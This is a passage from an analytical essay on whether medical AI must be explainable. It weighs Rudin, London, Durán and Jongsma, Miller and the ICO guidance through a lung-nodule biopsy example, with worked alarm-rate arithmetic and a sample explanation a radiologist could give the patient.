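The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many advocates treat using software as if it meant relying on it alone. The radiologist also has the images, which look suspicious even without a score. This reply is weaker when the score changes the decision. If the radiologist would have proposed the repeat scan without the software, the score has to justify the switch to a biopsy, because the other evidence does not.

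Blackman and Veerapen also argue that when software recommends a treatment, the clinician either has other knowledge to go on, in which case an explanation may help but isn't essential, or has none, in which case she couldn't assess the explanation anyway. But most clinicians are somewhere in between. A radiologist who could never have worked out a probability of 0.55 can still notice that the software has measured a blood vessel instead of the nodule.

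Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a score is also harder to combine with other evidence when nobody can read the model. Suppose the radiologist sees a pattern of calcium in the nodule that usually means it is harmless. The nodule formula has no term for calcium, so the radiologist knows that 0.55 is too high. With an opaque image model, the radiologist can't tell whether the score already reflects the calcium, so lowering it further might count the same evidence twice. Clinicians can therefore get less out of opaque models, though this doesn't show that such models should never guide care.

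### Accuracy in place of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should demand proven accuracy rather than explanations. Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the figurehead of that side of the debate. His argument starts from how little medicine knows about why treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false.

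London therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which testing has shown it to be accurate. He objects to any general preference for simpler models, because lost accuracy harms patients through missed disease and unnecessary tests.

This is a good argument against trusting an explanation just because it sounds right, but it does not support relying on the accuracy figures that developers usually report. The Copenhagen software did well on recorded calls, yet it made no significant difference in the live trial. London himself wants stronger evidence, from trials that compare the software with ordinary care and measure results that matter to patients.

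Durán and Jongsma support the accuracy-first position with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people have good reason to believe a result if the process that produced it is usually right, even if they cannot follow that process. For example, hospital staff may trust the chemotherapy dose that an opaque program calculates because the program has proved reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from checking results against known solutions and experimental data, testing whether they are artefacts of how the model was built, reviewing past successes and failures, and drawing on expert judgement.

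Durán and Jongsma also argue that a post hoc explanation only moves the problem, because people then need a reason to trust the second program that explains the first. This is a fair objection to a heat map whose faithfulness nobody has tested. But if a method has passed good tests, that record is enough by Durán and Jongsma's own standard. The objection also doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They introduce reliabilism as a theory that does not require transparency, but later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque model is reliable.

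Their more useful point is that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose software correctly detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some physicians would think it safer to give antibiotics at once. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Even with the same prediction, physicians still have to weigh the harm of treating against the harm of waiting. Likewise, the woman and her radiologist could both accept that her nodule has a 55% chance of being malignant and still disagree about the biopsy.

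### Two responses to unreliable explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a policy similar to London's, but their argument does not rely on gaps in medical knowledge. They object to the explanation methods themselves, whose failures can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Because suitable methods are lacking, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing on patients from the source of the training data and on patients from elsewhere. They caution against requiring explainability.

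Later work supports their assessment. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who took part in a study of heat maps, says the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate an individual decision. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still describes post hoc explanations as unstable and insufficiently validated in clinical use.

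Rudin is at least as critical of post hoc explanations as Ghassemi and colleagues are. In one of her examples, the heat map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might show a flute. If a heat map would support "harmless" as well as "malignant", it gives the radiologist no reason to believe either. But Rudin would replace the opaque model with an interpretable one, while they would keep it and test it more thoroughly.

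Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it would show a hospital how much accuracy it gains by giving up interpretability, and because Rudin concedes that the strict rule could drive companies away if regulators applied it too broadly. Neither proposal describes current practice. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026), post hoc methods dominate clinical AI.

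*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that they can improve users' working understanding, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The first two claims are empirical, so only experiments on clinicians can settle them.

Like a heat map, a validation result such as 90% sensitivity cannot show that the score is right for this woman, because it describes a group. But nobody is likely to mistake the percentage for a finding about her in particular, whereas a warm patch on her own scan looks like one.

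### What a readable model costs

If interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, London would have little reason to object to them. Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, and she has measurements to support this for tabular data.

One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. A 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models predicted equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results,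 spotting errors in the data and correcting them, which was easier with models people could understand.

Fewer inputs also mean fewer data entry mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. A patient could check three entries about herself but is unlikely to check 130.

None of these comparisons involves medical images. In a table, each column already means something, because somebody has measured the nodule and recorded the patient's age. A simple formula may then capture most of what remains. A single pixel in a scan means almost nothing, so a model has to learn which combinations matter. Rudin agrees that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has brought major gains in accuracy here.

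She believes that image models can still be partly readable. Her group built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to get its score, so the comparison is part of the calculation rather than an explanation added later. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses a similar network that examines mammograms using radiologists' case-based strategies. It argues that this moderate interpretability suits clinical purposes better than a strong version, which may not be feasible. That seems right, though a radiologist can see which past image the network matched and still not know why it found the two similar.

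Blackman and Veerapen think mathematics settles the matter. Let F be the set of all models that could do a task, E the subset that people can explain, and A(f) the accuracy of model f. Then

max over f in E of A(f) ≤ max over f in F of A(f)

because the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set. A demand for explainability can therefore never raise the highest accuracy that is possible in principle. This is true, but the cost it proves could be zero. It also concerns the best model that could exist, while developers have to find one with limited data. A restriction can help them do that if it stops the model from learning quirks of the training hospital. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers have other ways to prevent this, such as testing on patients they held back.

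Rudin argues that the cost is often small. Many different models may come within a small margin, ε, of the best accuracy, A\*. She calls them the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = {f in F : A(f) ≥ A\* − ε}

If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, and choosing that model lowers accuracy by at most ε. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect such models in many fields, not as a proof that one exists for every task. Even a small loss of accuracy matters, since one percentage point means ten more wrong classifications for every 1,000 nodules.

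Some methods for building interpretable models state the price openly. Rudin's rule lists come from minimising

error rate on the training data + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Someone has to choose λ, and for a cancer detector the choice is partly an ethical one.

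Developers have sometimes accepted a real loss of accuracy to get a model they can read. In one well-known case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the original prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the danger was in using it to decide who needs that care. He is right about what the data could show. But ranking asthma patients as lower risk would have improved the model's score in a test on past patients, so it is hard to see how testing alone would have warned anyone of a problem that reading the model could reveal.

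### Four hard cases

People who think explanations are unnecessary like to cite lithium. They argue that if a doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, she may also use a score without knowing how the software calculated it. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that the doctor does know which factors led her to prescribe lithium. She would hesitate, for instance, if the trials had included almost nobody like her patient. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the software's training data in the same way.

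A further difference, and one that is harder to answer, is that a model's accuracy can drop even in another hospital in the same city, whereas the effects that trials find for a drug often carry over to ordinary practice. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs unusable for eye-screening software that had outperformed specialists during training. Lithium shows that doctors can responsibly use a treatment without knowing how it works if they have good evidence that it does. For software, that evidence goes out of date sooner and is less likely to hold in other places.

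Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI to diagnoses that lack a known cause. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. Doctors also diagnose by exclusion, settling on a condition because they have ruled out the alternatives. Nobody thinks these patients are unable to agree to treatment, so Blackman and Veerapen see a double standard in demanding more from software. The comparison shows that a patient can make a decision without knowing what caused her illness, but it is less successful as a defence of opacity. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what she ruled out and how, so a colleague can notice a missing test. With an opaque model, nobody can inspect how the diagnosis was reached.

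A well-validated model may also be used on a patient unlike anyone in its data. Suppose the woman's lungs were scarred by old tuberculosis and almost nobody in the test data had such scars. The software might be well calibrated overall, but the figure of 55 in 100 would describe other people. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability depends on the setting. Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. In this case the radiologist most needs a description of the patients in the tests, as Blackman and Veerapen argue, and no explanation of the score can replace it. But the description helps only if somebody recorded scarring. An interpretable formula would at least show that scars do not affect the score, but not how far off the score is. A heat map that highlighted the scar and not the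 nodule would be a useful warning, although a normal-looking map would not mean that the score was reliable.

Finally, two equally accurate models may disagree about one patient. Two detectors that are each right for 90% of nodules can disagree about as many as 20%, because they may make their mistakes on different patients. Suppose a second program gave the woman's nodule 0.35, where the first gave 0.55. Both could be perfectly calibrated. The first might group her with patients whose nodules have a similar edge and the second with patients whose nodules are in a similar place, and the cancer rates in those groups could be 55% and 35%. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first program would raise an alarm.

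This is awkward for reliabilism, which gives the radiologist equally good grounds for two incompatible conclusions. It is also awkward for Rudin. She notes that when many models are about equally accurate, a small change to the data may lead an algorithm to choose a completely different one, and she welcomes the freedom this gives experts to pick a model they can read. A readable model isn't more likely to be right about this woman just because it is readable, but it does give the radiologist a way to investigate. If she can see that the programs differ over the spiky edge, she can look at the edge again. If both programs are opaque, the hospital can still run both and report the disagreement, which is more honest than reporting only the score from whichever program it happened to buy.

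### Do doctors explain themselves any better?

When a radiologist glances at a nodule and finds it suspicious, much of that judgement comes from thousands of earlier scans they could not list, and any reasons they give may be reconstructed afterwards. Durán and Jongsma cite an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people are wrong to demand more transparency from medical AI than from human decision-makers, and to assume that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

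One reply is that patients can question a doctor and hold her responsible, which are separate advantages. Suppose the woman asks whether the radiologist would still propose a biopsy if the edge were smooth. The answer may not give the real reason for the proposal, but it commits the radiologist to a position that a colleague can check. In one respect, software is easier to question, because anyone with access can run it on altered scans as often as they like, while a doctor who has given an opinion may start to defend it. But the software cannot use information it has no input for. If the woman mentions that her sister's lung collapsed after a biopsy, the radiologist can reconsider the recommendation, but the software's score will still be 0.55.

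Responsibility is a stronger argument in the doctor's favour, since software cannot lose a licence or owe anyone compensation. Critics cited in Blackman and Veerapen's review think it unfair to hold doctors responsible for software without giving them the means to check it. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison, because the radiologists who interpret MRI images do understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque models with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence. But poor evidence does not make a guideline opaque, because a clinician can still read it, see which patients it covers and find out that it rests on opinion.

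All this supports having a person answer for each decision, which is a different requirement from having an explainable model. When the decision is automated, as in the planned second phase of Utah's prescription renewals, the need for accountability is also a reason to require an explainable model. Blackman and Veerapen reject most arguments that explainability is necessary, but they accept that fundamental rights and fair procedure rule out opaque systems that decide alone.

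### What the explanation is for

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask what an explanation is for. Rudin's position is strongest when the purpose is to find errors. She cites a network that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. External validation might show that such a network does worse at another hospital, but someone still has to look inside the model, or at least at a heat map, to find out why. Even a rough explanation can help here, since an engineer only needs a clue to follow up.

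As London, Durán and Jongsma, and Ghassemi and colleagues argue, evidence that the software is accurate for patients like the one being treated is a better reason for a clinician to rely on a score than a plausible account of how the model produced it. An interpretable model helps the clinician adjust the score for facts it leaves out, but the model still has to be tested.

Assigning responsibility mostly requires records. Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument that, if a patient sues, court experts will need the model's parameters, its training and validation data, and the results of clinical tests, and may have to audit the system themselves. A heat map would add little to this, but the court would also want to know what the radiologist saw and why they followed or overrode the score. Amann and colleagues are right to treat the legal and medical perspectives separately from the technical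 one. Because these perspectives differ, one technical feature is unlikely to satisfy them all.

These positions are weakest at informing the patient. Durán and Jongsma come closest to doing so when they write that physicians need to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. With an interpretable formula, the woman could see why she scored 0.55, and with good validation she could judge how far to believe the score. She would still have to ask what a biopsy might do to her lung and what she would risk by waiting three months.

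## Explaining the decision to the patient

Suppose the woman's score did come from the short formula, and she has redone the sum herself. She has a complete explanation of the model's output, but she still doesn't know why the radiologist wants a biopsy, what she would risk by waiting, or whether the radiologist would have proposed one without the software.

If the score came from an opaque image model and nobody knew why it was 0.55, the radiologist could still tell the patient that a biopsy would probably show now whether she has cancer, that a repeat scan in three months would avoid the needle but give a cancer time to grow, and that the alarm only supported what the radiologist already thought. The patient would then know enough about the decision to agree or object, even without an explanation of the model.

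An explanation of a model describes how a patient's data led to its output. An explanation of a decision has to give the reasons, in her case, for choosing this care over an alternative. It also has to include the part the software played, so the two explanations can overlap. Suppose a radiologist would have chosen a repeat scan if the software had not raised an alarm. The patient then needs to know how far to trust the alarm. That depends mostly on how often such alarms are right, which the radiologist can tell her without knowing how the model works.

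*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor thinks chemotherapy would suit her better, but he follows an algorithm's recommendation of palliative care because its recommendations lead to better results on average. The algorithm aims for the most quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Alice might gladly accept six bad months to meet the baby, but even a perfect account of the algorithm's calculation would only tell her that palliative care scored higher on this measure, not how the two treatments compare for her own goal.

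Muralidharan and his co-authors conclude that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to see why it does. They think trust in the doctor is not enough. A doctor who says "trust me, I have known you for thirty years" may be right about what the patient wants, and she may have good grounds to believe him, but he has still made the decision for her.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* separates the reasons that explain why someone acted from the reasons that justify the act, and argues that patients mainly need the second kind. But a patient who asks for reasons usually assumes she is getting both. Suppose the radiologist had wanted to wait, changed course because of the alarm, and then told the woman only that spiky nodules are often malignant. That would be a good reason for a biopsy, but it wouldn't be why the radiologist proposed one. The explanation would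 be unfaithful, as a heat map can be, and the woman would wrongly believe that the radiologist and the program had reached the same view separately.

### Which alternative she has in mind

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to describe how people explain things to one another. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened (which he calls the fact) rather than another (the foil), even if they don't mention the foil. In one of his examples, somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that as well.

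Doctors can easily make the same mistake. If the woman asks why she needs a biopsy, the radiologist may reply that the nodule is 12 mm across and has a spiky edge. This explains why she needs follow-up, but it is also a reason to repeat the scan, so it doesn't explain why a biopsy would be better. To explain that, the radiologist has to say that three more months of possible growth are more worrying than the risk of bleeding or a collapsed lung.

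According to Miller, people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. A patient who feels well probably expected to go home, or at most to come back for another scan, so her "why?" most likely means "why a biopsy rather than waiting?" and not "why 0.55 rather than 0.3?" This is an inference, because many of the experiments Miller describes concern everyday events such as a car accident or a fight at school.

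When someone doesn't name a foil, Miller suggests using the normal case. A person whom software classes as at risk of glaucoma, an eye disease, could learn how her results differ from those of typical people without the disease. For the woman, this would be close to the SHAP contributions, which compare her nodule with an average one. They explain why her nodule raised an alarm when most don't, but she may be asking something else. The radiologist can ask her during the consultation what she had expected. She may also have no alternative in mind. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think people ask some why-questions out of curiosity, and "how did I get this?" could be one of them.

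People also explain selectively, picking one or two causes out of many, mainly those that distinguish the fact from the foil. Extra details can do harm. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both groups. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are told things for a reason. A radiologist who tells the woman how many layers the network has may lead her to give less weight to the spiky edge.

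Selecting which facts to explain becomes dangerous when the person explaining wants a particular answer. Miller notes that explanations can persuade, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better for getting people to act in a positive way. That might be acceptable for a program that encourages people to exercise, but it would defeat the purpose of consent. A radiologist who mentions the growth of the cancer but leaves out the risk of a collapsed lung has given a short, relevant and persuasive explanation of the biopsy. For consent, the radiologist also has to include the facts that count against the biopsy.

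Finally, explanations are social, meaning that people adapt them to the listener. In another experiment that Miller describes, participants explained why a man called George had committed an assault in a school fight. They chose different causes depending on whether the listener already knew about George or about the fight. If the woman is a nurse who has seen lung biopsies, the radiologist can skip explaining the needle and spend the time on the score.

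Miller adds that statistics alone rarely satisfy someone who asks why an event occurred, because people want a cause. The woman may well be unhappy with "a third of flagged nodules are cancers" as an answer to "why me?" But she also has to choose between two risks, and she needs the statistic for that.

### How much she needs to hear about the software

In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Frank Ursin and colleagues ask how much people need to know about diagnostic software for a patient to give informed consent. They distinguish four levels (disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability) and separate the level physicians must reach from what patients can expect. Their example is also from radiology, so the levels are easy to apply, at least roughly, to the woman's scan.

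Disclosure means telling the patient that software analysed her scan. It takes one sentence and lets her ask about the software. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* also calls for telling her how large a part the software played and whether she could get a diagnosis without it. In her case she could, since a radiologist can read the scan without the software.

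Intelligibility gives the patient an outline of what the software does, which is to compare patterns in her scan with what it learned from earlier scans and produce a score. This helps her avoid some serious misunderstandings, such as thinking that the software has examined her cells or made a diagnosis.

Interpretability means that someone can make sense of this particular output. The radiologist might check whether the alarm concerns the nodule or a nearby blood vessel. The patient benefits mostly through the radiologist, who can tell the two apart. Explainability requires an account of how the model got from her scan to a score of 0.55. This could help her challenge the score if, say, the software had used the wrong smoking history, but it would help much less in choosing between a biopsy and a repeat scan.

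Other authors use these words differently. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of 33 papers, notes that "explainable" in technical work refers to models with a post hoc explanation. Twenty-nine of the papers discussed transparency or one of these related ideas, but they did not clearly distinguish between them. A hospital that promises a patient "explainable AI" may therefore mean almost anything from a notice in the waiting room to a heat map.

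All four levels also concern the software. A patient could reach the highest one without learning that she could have had a repeat scan.

### The Information Commissioner's six types

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, starts from what the person affected might want to know. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation. That document is part of guidance the ICO produced with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code.

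| Type | What it covers | What the woman would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the outcome | Why the radiologist prefers a biopsy, and how the alarm counted |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and who can review the decision | Whom to ask for a second reading of her scan |
| Data | The data behind the decision and the model | Whether the software read her record as well as the scan |
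| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Whether the software makes more mistakes in women |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How many of its alarms turn out to be cancer |
| Impact | What the outcome could mean for the person and for society | What a biopsy or a three-month wait could do to her |

Each type of explanation has a process side, which covers how the organisation built and manages the system, and an outcome side, which covers what happened in one case. For safety, the process side would cover how the hospital tested the software, and the outcome side would cover whether it worked properly on her scan. A hospital can easily produce a leaflet about its processes, but the leaflet would be identical for every patient, so it can't explain her biopsy.

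The rationale explanation is the most important for her choice and also the easiest to get wrong. The ICO says it covers both how the model turned inputs into outputs and how staff applied the result to the person's own circumstances. A hospital could list SHAP contributions under this heading and believe it had explained the decision. Elsewhere, the guidance guards against this by advising organisations to also explain how and why anyone with a meaningful part in the decision reached a judgement with the software's help. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes the same addition for doctors, who used to explain why they recommended a particular plan and now also have to explain why they accepted or rejected the software's advice.

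The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* shows how a hospital might explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient. A neural network examines an MRI scan and gives a percentage probability that an area contains a cancerous growth, and a mapping tool highlights the area. The radiologist passes these results to the rest of the medical team, with information about the system's performance and certainty. The doctors then show the patient the highlighted scan and tell her how confident they are in the result, given the software's performance and the other clinical evidence. The hospital also trains its staff to plan how to explain to each patient the result and the role it played in the doctor's judgement.

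The clinician gives the rationale, impact, responsibility, and safety and performance explanations face to face, with a written copy. The data and fairness explanations follow on paper, by email or in an app.

Much of this is sensible, especially the plan for saying what role the result played. The highlighted scan is a weaker idea, because false alarms produce highlights too, and a patient who sees a red patch on her own lung is likely to take it for cancer. The ICO calls the scan an intuitive way to help the patient understand what is happening, and describes it as a picture of the cancerous region.

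Leaving fairness for later could also cause problems. In the example, the woman learns only from an email sent home that the training data may not represent everyone. If the software often gives false alarms for people like her, she needs to know before she agrees to a biopsy. The example is also about a diagnosis, so it doesn't need to compare one course of care with another.

### How often an alarm means cancer

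Suppose the hospital has checked its software on 1,000 nodules like the woman's and later found out that 50 were malignant. The software flagged 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 harmless nodules. So 45 of the 140 flagged nodules, or 32%, were malignant.

Counts like these are called natural frequencies. The same calculation with percentages uses the sensitivity of 90%, the false alarm rate of 10% and the 5% of nodules that are malignant:

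(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.32

Using counts gives the same result but makes it easier to see why it is so low. Harmless nodules outnumber cancers by 19 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces more alarms than the cancers do.

The woman's score cannot be read as a 55% chance of cancer, because only 32% of the flagged nodules were malignant. Every flagged nodule scored at least 0.5, so if the scores were calibrated for this hospital's patients, at least 70 of the 140 flagged nodules would be malignant. The hospital found 45, and there were only 50 cancers in the whole group. The scores are therefore too high for these patients. One likely reason is that the developers trained the model on patients from a specialist centre, where a larger share of nodules are malignant.

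Judging from the software alone, her own chance of cancer is probably below 32%. That figure is an average over all the alarms, including those for nodules that scored 0.95, and her nodule scored only just above the threshold. To get a better estimate, the hospital could count the cancers among past nodules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The 32% comes from 140 alarms, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 40%. The radiologist may put her chance higher because of the nodule's size and edge, as long as the score doesn't already reflect them.

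If another hospital used the same software, with the same error rates, on patients with a lower risk, the share would be much smaller:

| Per 1,000 nodules | The woman's hospital | Lower-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 50 | 10 |
| Cancers flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Harmless nodules flagged | 95 | 99 |
| All alarms | 140 | 108 |
| Share of alarms that are cancers | 32% | 8% |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 1 |

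The software's sensitivity and specificity are no worse at the second hospital, but about 11 in 12 of its alarms there are false. A doctor who told patients at both hospitals that the software is "90% accurate" would be telling the truth, but the patients would not learn of this difference.

Precision and sensitivity are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so higher precision means that a smaller share of alarms are false. The ICO's guidance gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of measuring accuracy, but a hospital needs higher sensitivity to reduce false negatives, which here are missed cancers.

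### Two explanations for the woman

If the score came from the formula, the radiologist could give her this explanation of the model:

> The software gave your nodule a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm at 0.5. The score depends on the nodule's diameter, whether its edge is spiky and whether you have smoked. Yours scored higher than an average nodule mainly because it is 12 mm across, then because of its spiky edge, and then because of your smoking history. If the edge were smooth, the score would be 0.31 and there would be no alarm.

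This is accurate and short, and she could check every number in it, but it doesn't make clear that she has a choice.

For the decision, Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is in practical terms, what its main limitations are, and which other options are viable. The woman also needs to know what the radiologist thought without the software. The explanation might then read as follows:

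> I recommend a biopsy of the nodule in your lung. The other reasonable option is to repeat the scan in three months and see whether it has grown. A biopsy can cause bleeding or a collapsed lung, and if the nodule is harmless, you will have taken that risk for nothing. If we wait and it is cancer, it will have had three more months to grow. I can't tell from the scan whether it is cancer. The software we use to check scans flagged your nodule. Out of every 100 nodules it flags here, about 32 are cancer and 68 are not. Yours scored only just above the alarm level, so this is a weaker warning than most. The software sometimes flags scars as cancer, but I see no scars near your nodule. We have not yet checked whether it works equally well for women and men. I looked at your scan before I saw the software's result, and thought a biopsy was the better choice because the nodule is 12 mm across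 and has a spiky edge. The software did not change my advice. If you would find a biopsy harder to face than three months of not knowing, the repeat scan is a sensible choice too.

This explanation doesn't require knowing how the model works, so the radiologist could give it for an opaque image model as well as for the formula.

The radiologist should claim to have looked at the scan first only if that is true. Ankolekar warns that a clinician who has already deferred to the software may only be repeating its conclusion. A hospital can reduce this risk by having radiologists record an opinion before they open the score. If the alarm had changed the radiologist's mind, the radiologist should tell the woman, "Without the alarm, I would have suggested the repeat scan." The woman would then have good reason to ask more about the alarm, because the case for a biopsy would rest largely on a warning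 that is wrong about two times in three.

### What could go wrong if she never hears how the model works

An explanation of the decision can sound excellent even when the model has made a basic mistake. For example, the network might flag a patient's nodule because of a marker that technicians place on scans of patients they are worried about. Unaware of this, the radiologist tells her in good faith that the software flagged the nodule, and she counts it as extra evidence. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a related objection from Bjerring and Busch: if clinicians cannot understand why an opaque system reached its result, they cannot explain this to the patient, and she cannot make an informed decision.

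The usual answer is that informed consent has never required patients to understand how an intervention works. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that patients need to understand only its risks and benefits, and a comparison with the leaflet in a packet of medicine, which lists side effects. They also quote a reply that explaining how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis can give the patient some dignity and help her accept it. That is a good reason to show the woman her nodule and point out its edge, but a weaker reason to show her how a network processed the pixels.

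Muralidharan and colleagues argue that explaining how a model works can mislead a patient. In their example, Hal has cancer, and an algorithm recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy. A faithful explanation shows that the algorithm gave a lot of weight to his playing badminton, because badminton players in the training data often did better, by its measure, with palliative care. Hal thinks this is absurd and chooses chemotherapy. But palliative care would have been better for him, because he loves food and chemotherapy would extend his life by only six months while causing nausea and mouth sores. The explanation distracted him from these good reasons to follow the advice.

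Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program, probably a language model, that would supply possible justifications for a recommendation and state what a patient would have to value for each to hold. The doctor would check the medical facts and the patient would check the values. In Alice's case, the program might justify forgoing chemotherapy on the grounds that it would add only six months and make her moderately less comfortable. Alice would answer that six months is exactly what she wants, and she and her doctor would ignore the recommendation. The justifications would not have to match how the first program reached its result. Muralidharan and colleagues think a patient who has good reasons for a decision shouldn't mind that a machine reached it for bad ones. As an analogy, they note that we don't stop condemning slavery just because some people oppose it for bad reasons.

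The comparison works for values, because people can judge for themselves whether slavery is wrong. Hal can likewise judge whether he would rather eat well than live six months longer, but he can't judge how long chemotherapy would extend his life, and the woman can't judge whether her nodule is malignant. Here the software's output is useful only as evidence. If it depends on badminton or a technician's marker, it may be much weaker evidence than it seems, however good the reasons someone later finds for it. A language model that can justify any recommendation will also justify the wrong ones. The doctor may catch a false medical claim, but Alice's doctor had already replaced his own judgement with the algorithm's.

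Errors in the model matter to the patient, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean she needs an explanation of how the model works. The developers and the hospital's staff are best placed to find a technician's marker, and she needs them to tell her what they found in a form she can use to make her choice. A useful test is whether a fact about the model would change how much weight she should give the alarm. For example, she should be told if the model performs poorly in people like her, but she doesn't need to know how many layers the network has.

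Suppose the hospital now compares women with men. Of the 140 alarms, 64 were for men, and 29 of those nodules were malignant. The other 76 were for women, and 16 were malignant. An alarm means cancer 45% of the time for a man and 21% of the time for a woman. The overall figure of 32% is correct, but the radiologist would mislead a female patient by quoting it. The 21% is a fact about the model that belongs in the explanation of her decision, even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

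The radiologist can only pass on what somebody has measured. If the developer tested the software on very few women, or won't release separate results for them, the radiologist should tell the patient. She may then prefer to rely on the radiologist's own reading, or ask a second radiologist to look at the scan without seeing the software's score.

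## What counts as a patient's understanding

Suppose a radiologist fully explains a decision to a patient, who nods, signs the consent form and says she understands. She has been told what she needs to know, but she may not be able to repeat it, or she may be able to repeat it but not use it to choose between a biopsy and a repeat scan. She may feel that she understands even if she can do neither. A report that patients "understood" therefore means little unless we know how their understanding was tested.

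### Four states and how to test them

| State | Test | What the woman would do | How she could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been told | Signed form | Sign below a list of risks | She signs without reading |
| Being able to repeat it | Recall questions | Name two risks of a biopsy | She has memorised the words |
| Being able to repeat it | Teach-back | Explain the plan in her own words | She rephrases what she heard but can't weigh it |
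| Being able to use it | Changed case | Say what she would choose if the odds were different, and why | She guesses, and nobody asks for her reasons |
| Feeling that she understands | Self-rating | Rate her understanding from 1 to 5 | She is confident and wrong |

A signed consent form is the weakest test of a patient's understanding. Temple Health describes blanket forms that contain only generalities, such as a statement that all the risks "have been explained and understood by the patient". Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, compare long consent forms to the terms and conditions that most people accept without reading them closely. The resemblance suggests to patients that nobody expects them to read the form.

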